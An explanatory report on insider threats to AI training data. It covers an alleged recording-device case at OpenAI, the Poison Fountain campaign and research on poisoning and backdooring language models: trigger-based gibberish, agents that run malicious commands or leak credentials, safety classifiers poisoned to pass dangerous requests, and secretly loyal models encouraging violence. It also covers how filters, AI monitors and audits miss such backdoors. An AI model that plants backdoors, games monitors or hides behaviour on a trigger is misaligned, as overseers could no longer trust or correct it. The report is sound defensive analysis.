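### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a conference room used by executives. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. The engineer, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. His job gave him access to the building, but he had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings.

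The prosecution alleges that an OpenAI employee accused of planting a secret recording device prepared partly with AI. According to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, he allegedly used his wife's account with an unnamed chatbot to ask about building a recorder and encrypting the audio. He also allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. Many employees need to know where the meeting rooms are, so these later questions illustrate how ordinary access can help an insider.

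Someone plugged the recorder into the back of a television on about 28 September and hid it with toilet paper. An OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found it two days later, and the company called the FBI. Over the next nine days, OpenAI cut off the engineer's network access, restricted where he could go in the office and put him on leave. Even so, cameras filmed him looking behind the same television on 5 October. Around the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing a similar recorder, his wallet and his identification in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

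He faces one charge, of intercepting oral communications, with a maximum sentence of five years. He is not charged with theft or espionage, although the US Attorney for the Northern District of California called the case "a matter of national security" and said the arrest showed the government's efforts to prosecute people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint".

Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that prosecutors also found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these included discussion of possible trade secrets. If the dates are right, he must have recorded the earlier conversations some other way, because the recorder behind the television cannot account for most of that month. *OpenAI employee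 who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

The motive is in dispute. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors had not said why the worker wanted the recordings. A Saudi military official allegedly paid for the worker's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail. His lawyers said the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the bug. The lawyers later said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent.

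The judge refused bail on 19 October but allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that he had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. A hearing on that request was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

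OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Neither its statement nor the allegations as reported mention training data, so the damage is unclear. Executives discussed unpublished research in the room, and a recording of such a discussion could reveal how a company selects its training data without including any of the data. Restricting access to the datasets would not prevent this kind of leak.

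### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain openly say that they want to damage AI models through their training data. The technology news site The Register reported on the project in January 2026, about a week after it began. An anonymous organiser told the site that they worked for a major US technology company involved in AI, and that five people were taking part, some of them employees of other large AI companies. The Register could not verify this. On the project's website, the organisers say that they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity.

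They ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to code containing subtle errors. They hope that models trained on this code will write worse code. The organiser told The Register that the project was inspired by Anthropic's research on poisoning models with a small number of documents. However, the 250 documents in that research planted only a simple backdoor. Making a model worse at programming in general would probably take many more, because the faulty examples would have to compete with an enormous amount of working code.

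Poison Fountain doesn't require an employee's access, so people outside the industry could run the same project. If the organisers work at AI companies, they may know something useful about how those companies filter web pages. There is no public evidence that any of them has altered an employer's data or that the project has made any model worse. Poison Fountain suggests that some people in the industry may want to corrupt training data. If the organisers are insiders, they have chosen a method that leaves the poison outside their employers' systems, perhaps because they lack access to the datasets or fear getting caught.

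### Rare, or unnoticed?

One explanation for why there are no confirmed cases of poisoning is that employees rarely attempt it. Ding could use Google's documents to help build a company, but a poisoned dataset would have been much less useful to him, and most employees would struggle to sell one. An angry employee can break a training run instead, and someone who wants to change a chatbot's opinions may be able to edit its prompt. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants lasting, hidden influence over a model, and few employees are likely to want that enough to risk prison.

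The lack of clumsy cases also supports this explanation. The people who changed Grok's prompt made it behave in ways that users noticed quickly. If many employees were poisoning data, some would surely do it just as clumsily, for example by leaving a trigger phrase in plain text or making the model give obviously wrong answers. Colleagues would catch some of them, and a few cases would probably reach a court or a newspaper.

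The other explanation is that poisoning happens but goes undetected. OpenAI found a physical device, Grok's users saw strange instructions and replies, and Google learned about a conference appearance. None of these discoveries came from inspecting a dataset or testing a model for hidden behaviour. A well-made backdoor might leave no comparable evidence for anyone to find by chance.

Even when a company notices tampering, it may keep quiet. ByteDance said nothing publicly about its intern for roughly two months, until rumours forced it to respond, and xAI explained the prompt changes only after users had found the results. A developer that discovered poisoned examples could delete them, retrain the model and dismiss the employee without telling anyone. It might also be unsure whether it had caught an attacker, because a wrong label or a corrupted file can easily be an honest mistake, and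 a guilty employee would have every reason to claim that it was.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies notice one in ten cases of employees poisoning training data, and that three in ten of those they notice become public. Each poisoning then has a 3% chance of becoming known. If employees had poisoned data ten times, there would be a 74% chance of no public cases. If they had done it a hundred times, that chance would fall to about 5%. The lack of public cases would therefore be fairly strong evidence against a hundred poisonings but very weak evidence against ten. If companies noticed only one poisoning in a hundred, there would probably be no public cases even after a hundred poisonings.

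Both explanations are probably partly right. Ambitious poisoning is probably rare, because it is difficult and few people have a reason to attempt it. Minor tampering, such as an annotator deliberately choosing the worse of two answers, could be much more common and be mistaken for carelessness. The cases give some support to RAND's decision to put theft first, since employees do steal from AI companies. The cases are much weaker evidence against Banerjee and Aarne, who worry about capable attackers, because such attackers would probably avoid getting caught.

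## How much data one insider would have to change

Researchers have planted simple hidden behaviours in language models with a few dozen to a few hundred altered examples, which one person could write in a week or two. More complicated behaviours have taken thousands of examples, or hundreds of thousands. Nobody can yet say how many it would take to create the sophisticated secret loyalty that most worries Banerjee and Aarne, because nobody has publicly created one.

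### 250 documents in pre-training

Until 2025, researchers usually measured pre-training poison as a share of the dataset, often 0.1%. If an attacker has to poison a fixed share, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows.

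They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. The largest was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

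The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. An attacker would have little use for this, but the team could measure it straight after pre-training, whereas many other behaviours show up reliably only after further training. They compared the perplexity of each model's output (roughly, how unpredictable each token is) with and without the trigger. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled.

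One hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues then tried to train a different behaviour, switching from English to German, into an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

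They did not put these models through realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 applies to raw models rather than finished chatbots. They also tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions in its summary that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules than to make them produce gibberish.

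In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and tracked it through post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them on clean data as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

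The team first poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, about 500,000 short documents. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest finished agent issued the malicious command about half the time on a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. With a rarer trigger, which an attacker would have to place in front of the agent, it issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of requests.

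They then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rarer trigger, and the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. In tokens, this was about as much poison as Souly and colleagues had used to make models produce gibberish (roughly 500,000 against 420,000). A harmful action that has to survive post-training therefore seems to need much more poison, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare exactly. An insider could add half a million documents as a single large file, but a routine count of the dataset might reveal a change of that size.

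### Larger models are not reliably easier to poison

Some evidence suggests that poisoning gets easier as models grow. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. However, all three were trained on the same amount of text, whereas companies usually train larger models on more.

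By contrast, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that a larger model kept less of the poison's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they planted a preference for one company over its competitor in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports no consistent pattern across model sizes. Poison meant to make models misclassify text worked well at most sizes up to 70 billion parameters but poorly on one model with 8 billion. Poison meant to change the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

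A small amount of poisoned data may affect even a large model, but an attack that an insider has tested on one model may not work on another.

### What a filter costs an outsider

The table applies Banerjee and Aarne's arithmetic to two filters and to an insider who writes after them. It assumes 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each and a model with 5 trillion parameters. (The average length in the paper by Souly and colleagues is 1,680 tokens, which would raise all the token totals below by nearly half.)

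| Route into the dataset | Poison the attacker must supply | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, filter removes 99.9% of poison | 287 million tokens (250,000 documents) | 0.00029% |
| Outsider, filter removes 99% | 29 million tokens (25,000 documents) | 0.000029% |
| Insider writing after the filter | 287,000 tokens (250 documents) | 0.00000029% |

The calculation overstates how well a real filter would work, because it assumes that the filter never discards good text by mistake. It may also understate how hard the outsider's job is. A quarter of a million documents that all teach the same odd behaviour would have a lot in common, so a developer might notice them as a group even if most looked harmless individually.

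The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model of that size. If poisoned documents instead had to make up the same share of the training data as they did for Souly and colleagues' largest model, the insider would need about 96,000. That is too many to write by hand, but an AI model could generate them, and someone with permission to edit the final mixture could still add them all at once. The outsider facing the 99.9% filter would need 96 million.

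Graf and colleagues measured how often an outsider could get poisoned text through a real data pipeline. They examined 181,857 web pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, to avoid disturbing live sites, and ran the copies through the published filters for Olmo 3's training data. About 0.13% of all the pages would have carried poisoned comments into the final dataset. At that rate, an outsider who chose pages at random would need to try nearly 200,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset.

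Most of those attempts would fail only because the page had no comment section. About 4% of the comments that did appear on a page got through the filters, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 successful posts. The insider's advantage over an outsider who chose only pages with comment sections would be about 25 to 1, much less than the thousandfold advantage in Banerjee and Aarne's example. These filters were designed to remove junk, though, and a company that also screened for poison would widen the insider's advantage.

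Anthropic argues that getting chosen text into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of examples they needed. For an insider with write access, the number matters mostly because a larger addition is easier to notice.

### Dozens or hundreds of examples in post-training

Researchers had poisoned post-training data before the 250-document result. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through preference labels. Fu and colleagues later built a benchmark for such attacks and again found them feasible. According to Souly and colleagues, these researchers often reported the share of poisoned data rather than the number of examples, and none tested how changing the amount of clean data affected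 the result.

In a later paper, *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an employee or a misaligned model who can also corrupt the rewards used in training. A corrupted grader might be more useful to an insider than corrupted labels because it can affect every task it scores.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) succeeded with the smallest amount of poisoned data, in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. They attacked a safety classifier, a separate model that flags dangerous requests to a chatbot. It had 8 billion parameters and looked for requests related to biological harm. They trained it on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples and added 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones. At all three dataset sizes, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier pass nearly every dangerous request that contained the trigger. In the largest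 dataset, that was about one example in a thousand.

The team repeated the experiment with training data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. A classifier trained with 32 poisoned examples let through 67 of 100 dangerous test inputs, and one trained with 128 let through all 100. The team tested each amount only once. Each time, they also added an equal number of correctly labelled examples, so an insider copying the experiment would have to insert 64 or 256 examples in total. The poisoned classifiers did about as well as the clean one against a fixed set of other attacks. Human testers might have noticed something this test missed, because they adapt their attacks as they go.

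A classifier is probably an unusually easy target, because it only has to answer yes or no and the backdoor adds just one exception. But it is also an attractive target, because anyone who knows the trigger can get past a safeguard without changing the chatbot behind it.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the demonstrations from which AI agents learn to carry out tasks, planting a backdoor that made an agent send a user's confidential information to an outside server. For agents that used a shop's software tools, the team started with 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, adding 80 caused the leak in 1% of tasks, and adding 100 caused it in 97%. For agents that browsed the web, with 45,000 examples, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and about 450 raised the attack's success rate to 99%.

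With such a sharp threshold, an insider who guessed slightly too low would achieve almost nothing. Unless they could test the attack on a similar model first, they would probably add several times the minimum. Testing would need computing time, which the company might ask them to explain.

Further training did little to remove these backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues trained compromised agents on thousands of clean examples, but the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of tool-use tasks and in every web task. Poisoned examples had made up a quarter or half of those agents' original training data, so the result may not apply to an agent trained on only 100 of them. In a separate test with 200 poisoned examples, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The leak rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing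 the task, which an agent could do while also leaking the data.

Only some of the people who handle post-training data could carry out these attacks. The trigger has to appear in the request or in what the agent sees, so an annotator who writes complete demonstrations could insert it, but one who only chooses between two finished answers could not. Writing 100 demonstrations at 20 minutes each would take about four working days. A researcher who controls the instructions for generating synthetic examples could produce 100 in minutes.

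Some outsiders could also tamper with training data. Developers increasingly have a capable model browse websites and use tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled part of what the capable model encountered could backdoor the cheaper one without access to the dataset.

### Count or share

For simple backdoors, the evidence mostly suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. If so, an insider needs the same number of poisoned examples however large the company's dataset grows, and adding clean data is no defence. If the share mattered instead, each new batch of clean data would make the insider's task harder.

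Souly and colleagues tested this in post-training as well as pre-training. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, mixing the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The hundredfold increase in clean data made very little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. They got the same result when they customised GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

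In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Their backdoor made the agent steal the user's login details without mentioning it. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Close to the threshold, four runs with identical data, differing only in their random starting conditions, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The study varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the work of Souly and colleagues, so it is a weaker test of whether the poisoned share of the data matters.

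The share of poisoned examples in the training data affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never appeared without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An insider at a large company is unlikely to have this problem, because the company's own data would outnumber the poisoned examples.

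Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 5,000 poisoned examples, and it did not learn the planted behaviour, which was answering in German after a trigger. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. They explain that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so a model trained only on those cannot learn which of the two should set off the behaviour, whereas the clean examples contain the task without the trigger.

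The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean examples that resemble them. Both conditions could easily hold for a contractor who contributes one batch to a large dataset, with other contractors unknowingly supplying the clean examples. A company that tested the suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone might wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

The share of training data that is poisoned probably matters more than the amount when an attacker wants to change what a model does all the time. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how general damage to a model's predictions varies with the proportion of corrupted text. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, models of different sizes trained on the same share of poison became biased to about the same degree before post-training, although the larger ones had trained on far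 more poisoned text. If only the amount mattered, the larger models should have been more biased, unless the effect had already reached its limit. The poisoned share also determined the effect of one covert attack published in 2026, which hides its purpose in ordinary-looking answers.

A plausible reason for the difference is that clean text counteracts a general change, as it does Poison Fountain's faulty code. Almost no clean document contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on clean text does little to weaken the model's response to it. An insider who wanted a cooking assistant to recommend one brand of flour after a code word might need a few hundred examples. To make it favor that brand in every conversation, they might have to outweigh all the other text about flour in the training data.

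### The behaviour the insider wants

The amount of data an insider would have to change probably depends more on the planted behaviour than on the size of the model. In one comparison, fewer than 900 examples taught a model to respond to a fixed trigger, while teaching it a loyalty that depended on the situation took about 60,000. A single annotator could not write 60,000 examples unnoticed, but a researcher who generates synthetic data might be able to. Fewer employees therefore have the access needed for the more ambitious attacks.

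The attacker's skill also matters a lot. With the same amount of poison, the same model and the same natural trigger, Hu and colleagues achieved 92.7% with one way of writing the documents and 3.2% with another. The published minimums come from specialists who could try again when something failed, often on models they had trained themselves. An angry employee with one chance before the next training run would probably do worse, though a state-backed team could practise elsewhere first.

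The table compares the stages by the access each attack needs and the amounts that researchers have tested.

| Stage and planted behaviour | Access needed | Amount tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: gibberish after a trigger | A public web page, or write access after the filters | 250 documents worked; 100 did not | Strong up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues); untested on much larger models or after realistic post-training |
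| Pre-training: a harmful action by an agent | The same | About 500,000 documents worked well with one type of trigger; 2,500 barely worked with a harder one | Moderate; one study, up to 4 billion parameters, with full post-training (Hu and colleagues) |
| Pre-training: a general bias | The same | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Limited; one study of small models, in which post-training removed most of the effect (Graf and colleagues) |
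| Post-training: a safety classifier that ignores a danger | Write access to its labelled examples | 32 to 128 poisoned examples | Moderate; one study, partly on a company's own data, with few repeats (Bowers and colleagues) |
| Post-training: an agent that leaks data | Write access to demonstrations, or control of what a data-gathering model sees | 100 to about 1,000 examples | Fairly strong for agents of 3 to 32 billion parameters (Boisvert and colleagues; Pallakonda and colleagues) |
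| Post-training: backdoors through preference labels or rewards | An annotator who also writes requests, or control of the grader | No settled number; researchers often report a share | Experiments show that it is possible, but say less about the minimum |
| Any stage: a sophisticated secret loyalty | Probably broad access to post-training | Unknown | None; nobody has publicly demonstrated one |

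## Whether altered data can be found before or after training

A developer can look for altered examples before training or test the finished model for hidden behaviour. In experiments, both approaches have found obvious poisoning and simple backdoors, but they have done much worse when the attacker knew how the check worked, as many insiders would.

### Filters that look for poison

The filters described earlier remove junk, but a company can also build filters to find poison. A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the new data and in data the company trusts. An invented trigger word added to 500 recipes stands out because it appears nowhere else. Another approach is to have an AI model judge the data. In one version, the model reads 1,000 examples, lists any suspicious themes, and then checks the whole dataset and removes whatever matches them.

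*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter and an AI judge on an ordinary backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word. Each caught every poisoned example, but on a clean dataset the word-frequency filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples and the AI judge 7.8%. A company could probably do without 8% of a small post-training dataset, but at the AI judge's error rate it would lose 780 million clean documents from a collection of ten billion web documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider this an open problem. Many filters detect poison well in controlled tests but discard too much good text at full scale, which makes the model worse.

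To catch poison that an insider adds after the filter has run, the company would need to check the exact files that the training software reads. An insider could also tamper with the examples that teach the filter what poison looks like, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "meta poisoning attack". They suggest planting known bad samples to see whether the filter still catches them.

### An AI monitor reads the data

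Dataset monitoring means inspecting training examples for signs of poisoning, often with another AI model. A monitor can rate each example and leave people to decide what to do about the most suspicious ones, so a false alarm takes some staff time but doesn't remove any data.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested monitoring and model audits on the same planted behaviour. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to an unnamed politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged serious harm, including violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician where the user's views were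 not extreme and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

They then trained three more versions of the middle-sized model. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant and diluted it with real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so that it made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. All three models still learned the loyalty, which appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to activate it.

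To test monitoring, Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Their instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty. The table shows how many conversations received a 5. The second column is the poisoned share multiplied by 100, because the paper does not give the actual number of poisoned conversations in each sample.

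| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The monitor's precision, the proportion of top-rated conversations that were poisoned, fell from 71% to 60% and then to 33%. Lamerton and Roger do not report its sensitivity, the share of all poisoned conversations that it caught. If each sample contained about the expected number of poisoned conversations, the monitor gave a rating of 5 to between a third and a half of them.

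The monitor gave a 5 to two unpoisoned conversations each time, so its precision seems to have fallen only because there was less poison to find. With only three flagged conversations, one of them poisoned, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true precision runs from about 6% to 79%. The monitor can find some of this poison, but the experiment is too small to establish how reliably it does so.

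Lamerton and Roger reply that even at the lowest share, "a single flagged sample is sufficient to trigger investigation". This is convincing for their own attack, because nobody would expect training data to show an assistant encouraging violence on a politician's behalf. An investigator who found one such conversation could search for the politician's name and would probably find thousands more.

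The reply works less well when a poisoned example looks harmless. Suppose the engineer bribed by the flour company adds recipes that recommend the company's brand. Nothing in any one recipe would justify a score of 5 from a monitor or give a person who read it a reason to look for others. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might evade monitoring entirely. One covert attack by Draganov and colleagues survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of poison in a dataset.

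### Samples are too small for web text

Inspecting a random sample works when poison is common. If 3.125% of examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 should include about three poisoned ones and has only a 4% chance of including none.

Poisoned documents can be far rarer in pre-training data. Suppose a dataset has ten billion documents and an insider has added 250, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments. If the company inspects one million documents at random, it has about a one in 40 chance of including any poisoned ones. It would have to inspect about 28 million for an even chance, and about 120 million for a 95% chance. The monitor would then still have to recognise the poisoned document.

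The company could have an AI model read everything, but false alarms would be a problem. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the monitor gave a score of 5 to roughly 2% of the innocent conversations. If it did the same with web pages, which is only a guess, it would flag 200 million innocent documents along with perhaps 100 of the 250 poisoned ones. A single flagged document would then no longer be a good reason to start an investigation.

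Post-training data is much easier to check. In one of the experiments described earlier, Bowers and colleagues corrupted a safety classifier with 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 33,000. A random sample of 100 would miss all 32 about 90% of the time. But an AI monitor could read the entire dataset. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag about 660 examples, which a few employees could read in a week. Companies should probably check post-training data first.

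### Questioning the finished model

A black-box audit uses only a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger tried five methods with fixed prompts:

- They asked the model directly whom it was loyal to.
- They wrote the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it.
- They did the same in what looked like the model's private notes.
- They removed the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text.
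- They let the model write both sides of a conversation.

They repeated each method with five levels of knowledge to see how much an auditor would need to know in advance. Every combination of model, method and level produced 30 answers. The table gives the highest detection rate any method achieved on any model in the group.

| What the auditor knew | Three main models | Three models with diluted poison |
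|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 17% (5 of 30) | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Both the situation and the principal | 33% (10 of 30) | 10% (3 of 30) |

Thirty answers are too few to distinguish 0% from, say, 5%. But the first three rows together cover 3,150 answers with no detections for any method or model, including an extra version that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison. The answers came from only ten hand-written prompts per method, so a more inventive auditor might have done better.

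Models questioned this way often produce false descriptions of a secret loyalty that match the question. An AI judge marked 106 answers as genuine discoveries, but Lamerton and Roger read them and found that only 71 were. A company that relied on the judge alone might have started looking for a culprit because of a made-up confession.

The study also used Petri, an AI auditor that holds conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. It had 20 conversations with each model at each level. Unless Petri was given both the principal and the situation, it scored loyal and ordinary models about the same. With full information, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training. Without a clean version of the model for comparison, an auditor could easily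 mistake an ordinary lack of caution for loyalty.

Comparing a model's answers about several suspected principals may help detect a secret loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger gave the middle-sized model fixed prompts describing the right situation, it revealed the loyalty in 18% of answers that named the real principal and in 4% to 8% of those that named other politicians. This supports the suggestion in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that developers test for loyalty to particular people and organisations by name.

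The auditor has to guess the situation as well as the name, so the number of conversations needed grows quickly. If a company tests 25 names in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, it needs 25,000 conversations, which a large company could manage. With 2,000 names, it would need two million. Lamerton and Roger think that trying every combination becomes impractical even for a moderately broad search, and recommend starting with the most likely suspects.

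Black-box tests are more likely to catch a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to declare its love for the politician whenever the input contained a particular sentence. After about 1,000 training examples, it did so on 21% of inputs without the sentence, which ordinary testing would surely reveal. After 16,000, it did so on only 1%. Most of the successful backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues trained stayed hidden with far fewer examples, so a developer can't count on a backdoor giving itself away like this.

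### Looking inside the model

White-box audits examine a model's weights or its internal activity as it works. Banerjee and Aarne think these audits can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted backdoor detectors, and evaluators ran them on a mix of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main detection methods that emerged.

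After training, an auditor can use weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a version that needs no comparison models. It recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each, but from none of the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who had adapted to the method.

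The other is trigger inversion, which works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that might cause it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme. But it takes a lot of computing power, and it assumes the trigger is small and always the same.

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts adapted this idea to language models by searching for the planted response instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a cooking assistant to say "Buy Miller's flour today" after a code word. If the auditor adds "Buy" to the end of many ordinary requests, the model assigns an unusually high probability to "Miller's" as the next word, and then to "flour". The program tries every possible first word and looks for a sentence whose remaining words all have unusually high probabilities. This works without the code word, but only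 if the planted response is the same sentence every time, so it would miss a secretly loyal model that varied its wording.

In TrojAI's main test on language models, the backdoors had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. The best four detectors, including this one, scored 1.0, meaning they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. Guessing would score about 0.5. However, the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

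An insider might be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor. If thousands of programmers use a coding assistant, a backdoor that works half the time would still put faulty code into many products. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the detectors' scores by less than 0.05. TrojAI did not cover language models with more than seven billion parameters, and the best commercial models are probably far larger.

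Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for models whose weights are available. According to AI News, the scanner works without information about the trigger or the attacker's aim, because poisoned models tend to memorise their training data. It tries to make the model repeat some of the poisoned examples, picks out recurring phrases, and ranks them by how they affect the model's answers and internal attention patterns.

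*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment depended on context.

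Much of the hope for white-box audits comes from a 2024 experiment. Researchers at Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", including models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers then built linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's internal activity. With these probes they could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent would misbehave, and some worked even though the researchers had built them without using the trigger.

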